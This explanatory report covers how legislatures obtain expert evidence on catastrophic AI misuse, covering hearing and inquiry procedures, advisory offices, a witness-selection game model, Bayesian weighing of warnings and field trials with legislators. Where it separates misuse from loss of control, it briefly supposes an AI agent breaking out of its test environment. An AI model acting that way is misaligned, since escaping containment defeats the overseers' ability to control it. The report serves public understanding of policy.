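# How Legislatures Gather Expert Evidence on Catastrophic AI Misuse

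## How legislatures obtain expert advice

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass harm, for example with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Since 2023, legislators in the United States, Britain and other countries have had to decide how seriously to take that danger and whether and how to legislate against it. Few of them have the training to judge it, so they depend on outside experts, including biologists, weapons specialists, researchers who test AI models and employees of the companies that build them. These experts give advice in several ways, from televised hearings to private briefings, and the format affects who is heard and how much of the evidence others can check.

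### Misuse, uplift and screening

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, whereas loss of control involves harm from an AI system acting outside what its operators authorised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction and reserves the term for the worst cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Committees need this distinction because the two risks require different remedies. A law that makes DNA companies check their customers helps guard against a would-be bioterrorist but does almost nothing about an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

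Much of the argument about misuse concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as internet search. A chatbot that explains how a toxin works gives no uplift if a search engine turns up the same explanation just as fast. Even a sound measurement of uplift can be presented so that it seems small or large. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 15% complete it with AI as well. Witnesses could accurately describe the difference as five percentage points or as a 50% increase.

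According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the few studies then available gave no clear evidence that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought that controlled studies and new benchmarks pointed to substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone provides, though they wanted larger studies to confirm it. Both assessments compare the help AI gives, often called "uplift", with what the internet already offers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes uplift as an increase in a person's knowledge or skills and gives no baseline, so help from a good textbook would also count.

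Gene synthesis screening comes up throughout the debate as a safeguard. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and screening means checking both the order and the customer for signs of danger. Bengio and colleagues consider synthetic DNA the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so screening catches people at the point where a chatbot's advice is no longer enough and they need physical material. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for these checks. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. However, NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss.

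### Why legislators need the help

The simplest reason legislatures seek expert advice on AI misuse is that the subject is hard and legislators come from other professions. *Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, notes that members of Congress are politicians who must write laws on matters that require scientific expertise. The same is true of vaccines and bridge safety, but AI misuse differs in the state of the evidence.

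Catastrophic AI misuse has hardly any track record, whereas AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks have produced many incidents that police and insurers can count. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments. Because expert judgement makes up a large share of the evidence for now, legislators can't bypass the experts and consult the evidence directly.

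AI companies hold much of the remaining information. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies themselves chose how to respond to those tests. Developers often keep key information proprietary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a civil-society project's summary of the review by Bengio and colleagues.

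Some evidence is kept secret for good reasons. A full account of how a model helped someone through the steps of making a pathogen would itself be a hazard. Some evaluators withhold their weapons results, and much of the relevant research is classified. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this classification as a reason why nobody can fully assess biological and chemical risk in public. So when a legislator asks to see the evidence, a witness may truthfully say that they cannot show it.

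Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or lets beginners do what they could not do before, and the answer affects how many people lawmakers have to worry about. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave the public exposed.

### The formats compared

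Public hearings and parliamentary inquiries are the formal routes, with written rules and a public record. Legislators can also invite experts to a closed forum, as US senators did on AI in 2023. These meetings have few rules beyond those the organisers set, and the press and public cannot attend. Witnesses can therefore speculate or admit doubt without it appearing in the news, but outsiders cannot check what they claimed.

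In a classified briefing, officials or cleared experts describe secret material to members, who may not repeat it in open debate. To hold a formal hearing on such material, a committee must vote to close it to the public. In the House of Representatives, this requires a recorded vote with a majority of the committee present, and the committee needs one of a short list of grounds. Danger to national security is one of them, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, an archived House guide.

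Working groups and commissions are temporary bodies of legislators, outside experts or both that study a subject and report recommendations. Congress can create them by statute or by other means, according to a volume on procedure that the U.S. Senate printed in the mid-1990s. Their terms depend on who drafts the founding document.

| Format | Who chooses the experts | Do they take an oath? | What the public sees | Must the government reply? |
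|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing (US Congress) | The committee's majority, led by the chair; the minority party can call some witnesses | Rarely at hearings on legislation, more often at investigations | Written statements, a transcript or recording, and usually the answers to follow-up questions | No |
| Inquiry with written evidence (UK select committee) | Anyone may write in; the committee picks those who speak | The committee can require it and rarely does | Most written evidence, transcripts and usually a report | Yes by convention, within two months, but the Speaker cannot enforce it |
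| Closed forum | The legislators who convene it | No | Whatever the organisers release, perhaps a guest list or a summary | No |
| Classified briefing | The committee asks; the agency usually decides whom to send | Not normally at a briefing; possible at a closed hearing | Usually nothing | No |
| Working group or commission | The legislative leaders or officials whom the founding document names | Not normally | Usually a final report, sometimes with a classified annex | Only if the founding law requires it |

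### An American hearing, step by step

The committee chair, who comes from the majority party, calls a hearing and has broad latitude over its subject and conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a committee may hold a legislative hearing to collect ideas for a bill before anyone has written it. It may also hold an oversight hearing on how an agency is doing its job, or an investigative hearing into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private companies.

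Committee staff next identify possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation. Committees generally try to cover a range of views but may invite witnesses from only one side, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026). A House rule that dates from a 1970 reform act entitles the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing, if a majority of the minority members ask before the hearing ends. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

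Members seldom invoke either rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings: The "Minority Witness Rule"* (2025) describes the House version as a backstop that gives the minority bargaining power. The parties usually negotiate the minority's share of witnesses instead. In 2011, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011), some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others gave it one per panel. This is a crude way to achieve balance on a technical subject, because the parties pick the witnesses and a scientific dispute that does not follow party lines may go unrepresented.

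Most people invited to testify accept because they like the chance to put their views on record. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In principle, a subpoena can cover a company's unpublished test results, although each committee has its own rules on who must approve the order.

Witnesses then file a written statement, in the Senate at least a day before the hearing, though many committees ask for it earlier. In most committees the statement can be any length, and it tends to contain the careful qualifications because the spoken version is a summary. House witnesses from outside government must also disclose certain interests. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2015) describes the rule at the time as covering federal grants and contracts. A university biologist would therefore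 have had to disclose a government grant, but a consultant would not have had to disclose payments from an AI company.

At a hearing, members make opening remarks, witnesses summarise their statements, and then questioning starts. House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness. Senate committees set their own limits, and several also use five minutes. If forty members each take one five-minute turn, the round lasts more than three hours, but no member has more than five minutes to pursue a technical point. To allow longer exchanges, House committees can give selected members or professional staff up to an hour of extended questioning, split equally between the two parties.

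After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. A witness who could only mention a test result briefly at the hearing can use these answers to explain the method, with time to check the explanation. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026). The formal process ends there, and the committee need not write a bill, base one on what it heard, or produce any findings.

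### A British inquiry, step by step

A House of Commons select committee is a cross-party group of members of Parliament (MPs) that examines a government department or a theme that spans several. Departmental committees have up to 11 members. The House of Lords has its own committees, which cover specialist subjects and can spend more time on them, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*.

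A British committee first chooses a subject and publishes a call for evidence with terms of reference, the questions it wants to answer. Anyone may respond by uploading a submission, including an academic unknown to politicians. This is the largest difference from Congress, where a person needs an invitation to testify. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) asks for short submissions in plain English, with original text and recommendations for action. The committee may decline a submission, and it publishes most of those it accepts. Contributors can ask for anonymity or confidentiality, but the committee makes the final decision. It typically does not publish classified or commercially confidential material.

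Members and staff read the submissions to draft questions and decide whom to hear in person. They may also appoint specialist advisers, usually academics whom Parliament pays by the day, to tell the committee when another expert claims more than the evidence supports. Congressional committees rely on their staff for this.

Oral sessions last up to about two hours. Witnesses show no slides and usually make no opening statement, so the MPs go straight to questions. If all 11 members attended and shared the time equally, each would have about eleven minutes. A witness who lacks an answer can send it in later. The *Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871* allows any Commons committee to administer an oath, but committees rarely do so. They also rarely use their formal power to insist on attendance or documents. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, whether or not the witness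 is under oath. The law protects witnesses from being sued or prosecuted over what they tell the committee in formal evidence. UK Parliament's *Privilege, confidentiality and FOI for select committees* warns that this protection does not cover repeating the same words outside the committee, for example to a journalist.

The members then try to agree on a report. They work on the draft in private, and leaking it is a contempt, partly because a leak can prevent consensus on a contested point. The finished report lists the witnesses and footnotes the evidence it uses, so readers can trace a recommendation to the person who suggested it.

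The government should reply within two months, but this deadline is only a convention, and nobody can force the government to adopt a recommendation. When an MP complained in June 2026 that the health department had ignored testimony about cosmetic procedures, the Chair of the House answered that there was "no power to compel" a response, according to *Point of Order* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Still, a minister who rejects a recommendation normally has to explain why in writing, which no American hearing requires.

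### The permanent advisers

Witnesses advise a legislature only briefly, but legislatures also employ advisers, who can help members work out what to ask and whether the answers made sense.

In Washington, the Congressional Research Service acts as nonpartisan staff shared by members and committees of both parties. Its November 2026 biosecurity briefing gives members a short, useful summary of how AI might help design dangerous DNA, what existing policy covers, and what Congress could do next, from writing the screening policy into law to leaving the matter with the executive branch. The briefing also shows the limits of this work, since it reports that some researchers see a danger of misuse and others think AI's capabilities in biology are overstated, but doesn't tell members which view is right.

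The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has more influence. Its staff examine how federal agencies spend money and run programmes, and they recommend changes. Federal law requires the head of an agency to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about those recommendations. The office also assesses new technologies, but it mainly reviews the government's own performance.

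The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology advises both Houses of the British Parliament on science. Its advisers interview researchers, officials and companies, then write short briefings that outside experts review before publication. Like the Congressional Research Service in the United States, it presents the evidence and leaves the decision to the politicians.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study problems of this sort, under a board of senators and representatives with equal numbers from each party. The office's staff spent months or years on each study, and panels of outside specialists challenged the drafts. In 1993 the office published a major assessment of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995 to save money. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it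 could be revived by funding it and hiring staff.

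## Models and experiments on how testimony informs legislators

Whether legislators learn anything from a hearing depends partly on why they held it. Political scientists have two main explanations for hearings, that committees use them to gather information and that members use them to display positions they already hold.

The first account starts from the fact that no member can master every bill, and a member who does master one cannot easily convince colleagues that they have. In the late 1980s the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel built formal models in which a legislature gives committees special powers and gets expertise in return. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), a dissertation on how state legislators learn about bills, describes a case that fits these models, in which a state legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs as part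 of a wider reorganisation. The median member of the lower house cosponsored (publicly signed up to) 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last assembly with the committee and 4.7% in the first one without it. Cosponsorship of other bills showed no such drop. Members may have become reluctant to back bills that nobody had explained to them, though something else may have changed at the same time.

A well-known study of a Senate committee that took evidence on price controls in 1946 supports the second account. The committee's members held the same views after the hearings as before. At the hearings on the 2012 attacks in Benghazi, members spent so much of their time giving their own opinions that Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, had almost none left to answer. Such hearings can still have political effects. For example, investigations of a president can lower his approval rating if the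 press covers them.

### Park's model of witness selection

Because a member can have both motives at once, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park included both in one model in *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (2017). The model treats the choice of witnesses as a game.

The committee has a chair and one minority member. A third player represents the full legislature, or floor, and makes the final decision. There are two policies, only one of which suits the facts, and before the hearing everyone thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. In a hearing on AI misuse, the two policies might be a law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders and no law at all.

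The chair first decides whether to hold a hearing. If there is one, the chair invites two witnesses and the minority member invites one. Both members can choose between advocates, who always support the policy of the member who invited them, and neutral witnesses, who point to the right policy 80% of the time. Everyone knows which witnesses are advocates. The floor wants the right policy, so it ignores the advocates and follows the majority of the neutral witnesses. If they split evenly, or if none came, it tosses a coin.

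The floor earns 1 for choosing the right policy and 0 for the wrong one. Committee members also earn nothing from a wrong policy, but a right one is worth 1 to a member who favoured it and 1 − *d* to a member who favoured the other. Park calls *d* the level of disagreement. At *d* = 0 both members want only the right answer, and at *d* = 1 a member gains nothing when the other member's policy is chosen, even if it is correct. Since each policy is equally likely to be right, a correct decision is worth 1 − *d*/2 to a member on average. Members also earn a political reward, *q*, for each advocate they invite. A hearing lowers each member's payoff by 0.2.

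The floor chooses correctly 50% of the time with no neutral witness and 80% of the time with one. A second neutral witness adds nothing, because the confidence the floor gains when the two agree is exactly offset by its having to guess when they disagree. A third raises the success rate to 89.6%. An even-numbered witness adds nothing only if the two policies are equally likely to be right at the start, so real committees needn't worry about this.

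The first neutral witness therefore raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × (1 − *d*/2) to a member. If *q* is larger than that, both members invite only advocates and the hearing is pure grandstanding. All three witnesses are neutral only if *q* is at or below 0.048 × (1 − *d*/2). This threshold is low because the chair could replace two neutral witnesses with advocates and collect the reward twice, while the floor's success rate would fall only from 89.6% to 80%. When *q* is between the two thresholds, the committee invites one neutral witness, and each member would prefer that the other invite that witness.

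If the members fully agree, the two cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.048. If they completely disagree, the cut-offs fall to 0.15 and 0.024. So even a committee that wants only the right answer will lose two of its three neutral witnesses once there is a modest reward for posturing.

Park then considers a floor that already leans towards the chair's policy, with *d* now measuring the floor's bias as well. Suppose one neutral witness supports the minority's policy, giving it an 80% chance of being right. Choosing that policy is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *d*) to the floor, against 0.2 for staying with the chair's, so the floor will switch only if *d* is below 0.75. The minority member therefore has a good reason to bring a neutral witness when the floor is moderately biased, since nothing else will win the vote. If the floor is extremely biased, even a neutral witness won't change the result, and everybody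 grandstands.

### What the students did

Park tested the model on 135 students at New York University. Each student kept one role for all 40 rounds, and the groups of three changed every round. A prize hidden in one of two boxes represented the right policy. Advocates always named the same box, and neutral witnesses named the correct one 80% of the time. The student in the floor's role then chose which box to open. Students earned an average of about $15.

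There were five versions of the game, with three sessions of nine students for each.

| Version of the game | Reward per advocate (*q*) | Disagreement (*d*) | Hearings held: predicted, observed | Neutral witnesses per hearing: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, no disagreement | 0 | 0 | 100%, 94% | 1 or 3, 2.99 |
| Reward only | 0.2 | 0 | 100%, 97% | 1, 1.15 |
| Reward and disagreement | 0.2 | 1 | 100%, 98% | 0, 0.40 |
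| Smaller reward and disagreement | 0.1 | 1 | 100%, 73% | 1, 0.70 |
| Smaller reward and disagreement, biased floor | 0.1 | 1 | 50%, 25% | 0, 0.17 |

The reward for posturing had the clearest effect. When Park introduced it, the average number of neutral witnesses fell from almost three to just over one. Adding complete disagreement lowered the average further, to 0.40, but this second drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), with only three sessions per version. A biased floor led to fewer hearings and fewer neutral witnesses at those held.

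The students' choices differed from the theory's predictions in several ways. In the game with the smaller reward and a neutral floor, chairs skipped about a quarter of the hearings that the theory predicted they would hold. The net gain from these hearings was small, since a chair who brought one neutral witness and one advocate could expect to gain 0.25 from a hearing that cost 0.20. About a third of the hearings in this version had no neutral witness, although the theory predicted one. Park suspects that the conflict between the members was so prominent that the students undervalued neutral advice.

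Some of the other failures look like poor coordination. In the version with a reward and no disagreement, each member could leave it to the other to bring the neutral witness. In 19% of hearings neither did, and in 26% the committee had two neutral witnesses, the second of whom was useless.

When the floor was biased, the minority player still brought a neutral witness to 24% of hearings, although the floor had no reason to listen. The chairs never brought one. Park attributes the minority's choice to imperfect reasoning by students who hoped that the floor might change its mind. She expects the majority to supply the informative witnesses on new technical issues, and the minority to supply them on old issues that divide the parties.

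It isn't obvious which kind of issue AI misuse will be. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and asks whether it will stay that way. In Park's terms, low disagreement should help committees learn. But as the public pays more attention to AI, the reward for publicly taking a side presumably grows, and in the experiment that reward did more damage than disagreement did.

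Park argues that politicians calculate better than students, so the effects should be at least as large in a real legislature. That is plausible but untested. A bigger problem is that her players knew exactly which witnesses were neutral and how often they were right, while legislators who hear from a biologist and an AI executive know neither.

### How far a warning should move a committee

Suppose that a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is serious, and a witness then warns that it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the committee should now assign:

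chance that the risk is serious, given the warning = (prior chance × how often the witness warns when the risk is serious) ÷ (how often the witness warns overall)

In an example with invented numbers, 100 out of 1,000 risks of this kind are serious. A careful witness warns about 90% of the serious risks and 10% of the others, which makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. After a warning, the committee should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that a risk is serious from 10% to 50%.

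A second, more anxious witness warns in 95% of serious cases and 60% of the others. This witness misses fewer real dangers than the careful one, but gives 540 false alarms along with 95 correct warnings, so about 15% of the warnings (95 of 635) are correct. A third witness warns in all 1,000 cases, 100 of which are serious, so a warning leaves the committee's estimate at the original 10%.

A committee needs to know how often a witness would have given the same warning if the risk were not serious. Credentials matter only so far as they help the committee judge this. The third witness would have given the warning either way, so the committee learns nothing from it, even if the witness is a Nobel laureate and happens to be right.

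If the anxious witness instead says there is nothing to worry about, the committee should lower its estimate from 10% to about 1.4%, because this witness almost never stays calm in a serious case.

Extra witnesses help only if they bring separate evidence. If a second careful witness independently gives the same warning, the committee should raise its estimate from 50% to 90%. If both witnesses are repeating the result of one company's test, the second adds almost nothing, even if they come from different universities.

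These models and experiments don't determine what a committee should do. If the harm would be terrible and the remedy imposes little burden, a 10% risk may already justify a law, without testimony that the risk is higher. Testimony matters most when a small change in the committee's estimate of the risk would change its decision.

### When to believe a company about its own product

Companies usually have a reason to play down the dangers of what they sell. Suppose a reluctant company would warn a committee in 40% of serious cases and only 2% of the others. If the committee initially puts the probability of serious danger at 10%, a warning should raise that estimate to 69%, even though the company stays silent in most serious cases. This is why people trust an admission that hurts the person making it. The company's silence is weak evidence of safety and should lower the estimate only to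 about 6%.

An AI executive who calls the product dangerous may still be serving the company's interests. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned senators in 2023 that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, he was not obviously helping his sales. But regulation can cost small rivals more than it costs a large company with lawyers and a testing team. A warning that a model could help build a weapon also advertises how capable the model is, which may impress investors. A company with either motive has a reason to warn even when the risk is slight, which makes it more like the anxious witness in the example.

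This can happen without anyone lying. People who already fear AI may choose to work at a company that talks about its dangers, and they would then sincerely warn of danger whether the evidence was weak or strong.

The bias is also hard to measure. Catastrophic misuse has so little track record that a committee can't check AI executives' warnings against outcomes, as it could with a weather forecaster's predictions. Two legislators could hear the same warning, assume different false-alarm rates and reasonably reach different estimates of the risk.

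*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reviews theory suggesting that lobbyists are more persuasive when legislators can verify their claims or will meet them again. When making a claim takes no effort and carries no risk, legislators have little reason to listen to someone whose aims they consider extreme. A test that an independent laboratory can repeat is therefore much better evidence than an executive's opinion of the test.

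A company's warning is also more credible if the company loses money by acting on it. A company that delays a profitable model because of a test result is unlikely to be doing so for publicity alone. The extra safeguards that several developers added to their models in 2025 are evidence of this kind, but only to the extent that they were expensive or drove customers away. A committee could also ask what result would have led the company to report no danger. If the company set that threshold in advance, and some of its models have fallen below it, members have at least a rough idea of how often it warns of danger.

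Legislators also benefit from judging evidence of a danger separately from the proposed remedy. A company may have sound evidence that its model helps with weapons, but prefer a licensing scheme out of self-interest because its rivals can't afford it. Legislators can accept the evidence and still be suspicious of the scheme.

### Trials with real legislators

Researchers have run several randomised trials on serving legislators, mostly by giving information to members or their staff in writing or in person. None of the trials described here randomised testimony at a hearing, so they show how legislators respond to expert information without cameras or opposing witnesses.

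The experiment closest to this subject, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), tested what gets a legislator's attention. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails gave expert information, some told a story, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured attention by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

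Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control emails, and the researchers judged the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so the difference in percentage points may have been small. The researchers' summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that the ethical and economic versions did equally well with both parties.

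The trial ran in late 2021, according to an extract on The Living Library. That was a year before ChatGPT appeared. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, so the same email might get less engagement now that most legislators have heard a lot about AI.

A click shows interest in a subject, but a legislator who clicks on a story may still dislike the policy presented with it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested emails to state legislators about childhood adversity and behavioural health, and found that the effects of adding economic evidence and local figures differed by party.

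#### Linking researchers with congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, ran an experiment on child and family policy with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Project staff asked each office in the treatment group what it was working on and what it needed to know. They then arranged meetings between the office and suitable researchers, whom they had trained to work with policymakers. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials.

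In a survey about six months later, staff in the treated offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than control staff did. The groups did not differ in how much they valued research for designing a policy directly or for defending a position they already held. The researchers also read the 405 bills on children and families that the offices introduced in six months, and found language about research evidence in 108 of them. 23.3% more of the treated offices than of the control offices had written at least one such bill. The treatment did not make offices more likely to introduce child and family bills in general.

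This is good evidence that a relationship with researchers can change what congressional staff write, but weaker evidence that they wrote better laws. The coders counted calls for further studies as well as references to scientific findings, so a bill could qualify just by requesting new research. A sponsor can also cite a paper to justify a decision already made. Some of the same researchers later measured public statements instead, in a randomised trial with state legislators that Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) report in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*.

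*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) describes a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, in which bills that explicitly mentioned scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But sponsors with experienced staff or a serious chance of passing a bill may also be more likely to cite research, so adding citations to a bill that would otherwise fail probably won't get it passed. Even when both parties cite research, they may rely on different evidence. The Journalist's Resource summarises an analysis of 25 years of documents from congressional committees and think tanks, in which Democrats and Republicans cited largely different studies.

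#### Briefing members in person

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports a trial that measured legislators' actual positions on bills. Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. Over a month, he briefed 76 legislators one to one on bills he had selected at random from a set of 16. Each briefing covered the problem a bill addressed, what the bill would cost and how it would change the law. He then compared each legislator's positions on the bills they had been briefed on with their positions on the others.

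Briefings increased cosponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points, since members cosponsored few of these bills to begin with. The effect was largest among legislators already inclined to support a bill. Those inclined against it remained unconvinced, so the information widened the gap between the two groups.

One bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Members who received that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This evidence comes from only one bill, but it suggests that members were responding to what he told them, not just being polite to a visiting intern.

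Using a second year of data, Zelizer also estimated that having an officemate who had received the briefing was nearly 80% as effective as receiving it oneself. An expert who persuades a few committee members may therefore influence many more who never attended, whether or not the expert is right.

#### Does the messenger matter?

If legislators update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same facts should persuade them less when they come from someone with a stake in the issue. Camp and colleagues tested this in the lower house of a southern state, with 81 legislators and 16 veterans' bills. A disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed some legislators, and a caucus staffer gave others the same information.

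Members supported 16.3% of the bills they had not been briefed on, 13.5% of those the campaigner had briefed them on and 26.7% of those the staffer had. By chance, the staffer had more often drawn two bills that were already popular. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's effect shrank to 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The campaigner's was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The researchers conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. Zelizer's earlier trial makes this more plausible, but the comparison is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

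In three further trials in a northern state, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators at a time with information on education funding and asked for a supportive tweet. None had a detectable effect, and in the last trial no legislator in either group tweeted. With so few tweets, a small effect would have been hard to detect, and much lobbying happens in private anyway. Camp and colleagues also mention a trial in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their staff, but only when they took the staff to dinner.

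Legislators can turn to their own staff for information only if they have staff. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, one interviewee recalled that after budget cuts shrank the legislature's research staff, lobbyists were the ones who knew the subjects.

### Applying the results to rare catastrophes

All the field trials measured whether information changed what legislators did. A persuasive witness who was wrong would have produced just as many clicks, citations and cosponsors as one who was right. Only Park could tell whether information led to the right decision, because she knew which box held the prize. Zelizer's flawed bill comes closest to this outside the laboratory, since a reader can find a drafting error in the text. Nobody can check a forecast about engineered pathogens in this way before voting on it.

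The issues in the trials also differed from AI misuse. Veterans, students and parents know when a policy is meant for them, and they thank the politicians who help them. A law that makes DNA companies screen their customers imposes costs immediately, and its benefit is that an attack doesn't happen. Legislators might respond less to experts on AI misuse because no constituent is asking them to act, or more because they have fewer fixed opinions about it. The trials provide no evidence for favoring either guess.

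More support among members doesn't necessarily change the law. In later experiments by Zelizer, members of a bipartisan caucus discussed randomly chosen bills. According to PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, the discussions doubled support for those bills but rarely changed them. Technical laws probably depend more on the few people who draft and amend them than on the average member. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have their influence earlier, on gatekeepers and drafters, whereas their own trials began once the text was mostly settled. Influence on a single person, such as a committee chair, is difficult to test in a randomised trial.

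A better experiment on AI misuse would give legislators the same technical findings, some alarming and some reassuring, from a company, a university and their own staff. Researchers could then see whether legislators discount a company's warnings and trust its reassurances, or do the reverse.

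## What witness records and transcripts show

Randomised trials show how legislators react to information that someone else chose for them. In Congress, committees choose their own witnesses and leave a public record of whom they invited and what they said.

### Who testifies in Congress

Ban, Park and You compiled the largest record of this kind for *How Are Politicians Informed*, covering 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They built a list of about 1.06 million organisations and employers from lobbying disclosures, political donation records and similar sources, and sorted them into 18 types. They then matched the list to the witnesses' stated affiliations, partly by computer and partly by hand. About 3% of the witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

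Federal agency officials made up 25% of the witnesses who were classified by type, the largest share of any group. State and local governments supplied 10.6%, corporations 8.9%, and think tanks and universities together 8.5%. Citizens who spoke for no organisation made up 2.8%.

These types are broad. The head of an AI company would count as a corporate witness, like a car executive, and a virologist would be grouped with a think-tank analyst who has never worked in a laboratory. The researchers also considered sorting witnesses by ideology, but the usual method relies on political donations, which many witnesses have never made. The data therefore show who employed each witness, but not which side they took.

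The mix of witnesses varies widely between committees. Federal officials dominate the witness lists of the House committees on armed services and foreign affairs, while business has a larger share at the committees on banking, agriculture, and energy and commerce. AI misuse could plausibly come before several of these. If past patterns hold, a hearing on engineered pathogens would draw mostly on officials if the armed services committee held it, and much more on executives if energy and commerce did.

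Over the decades, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rose gradually, while the shares from membership associations and local government fell. The total number of witnesses fell much more. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and by the late 2010s Congress was hearing about a fifth as many as at its peak. Some of the drop at the end occurs because Congress had not yet published all of its hearings. Ban and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect a cut in the number of subcommittees in 1995 and a shift of power from committee chairs to party leaders.

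### Which witnesses give analysis

Ban and colleagues define analytical information as falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. To measure it in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted words associated with reasoning and with requests for information, then divided that count by the total number of words each witness spoke.

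These keywords made up the largest share of testimony from federal officials and researchers, and the smallest share from unaffiliated citizens and representatives of religious bodies. After adjustment for the committee, the issue and other features of the hearing, the gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points. For testimony of average length, 1,923 words, that is about 32 more keywords from an official than from a citizen.

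That is a modest gap on an indirect measure. A confident but false forecast about AI and pathogens could contain as many keywords as a true one, and a nurse's account of an outbreak might be more useful to a committee than either.

In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues also checked a single subject, climate change, and found that officials, academics and think-tank staff again cited the most research at House hearings. Across all subjects, testimony was more analytical when more members attended and spoke, and less analytical before committees whose members were further apart ideologically.

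### How committees' motives affect invitations

A House committee can hold a hearing on a specific bill or on a subject for which it has no bill yet. Ban and colleagues found that committees without a bill invited relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. Committees with a bill invited more witnesses overall, and a larger share of them came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. The researchers' explanation is that chairs use hearings to learn before they have taken a position and, once they have a bill, to find out who will support it.

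Hearings on bills also had a more diverse set of witnesses, meaning that two witnesses drawn at random were more likely to belong to different types. The researchers calculate the diversity score by squaring each type's share of the witnesses and subtracting the sum of the squares from 1. Two witnesses from companies and two from universities score 0.5, and four witnesses of four different types score 0.75. Four academics score 0 even if they disagree about everything, so the score reflects where witnesses work and may miss differences in their views.

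If AI misuse follows the average pattern, legislators are most likely to invite scientists before anyone has written a bill. Scientists can then describe the danger and the options, but they cannot point out badly drafted definitions because there is no text yet. Once there is a bill, more of the witness seats go to groups that the law would affect.

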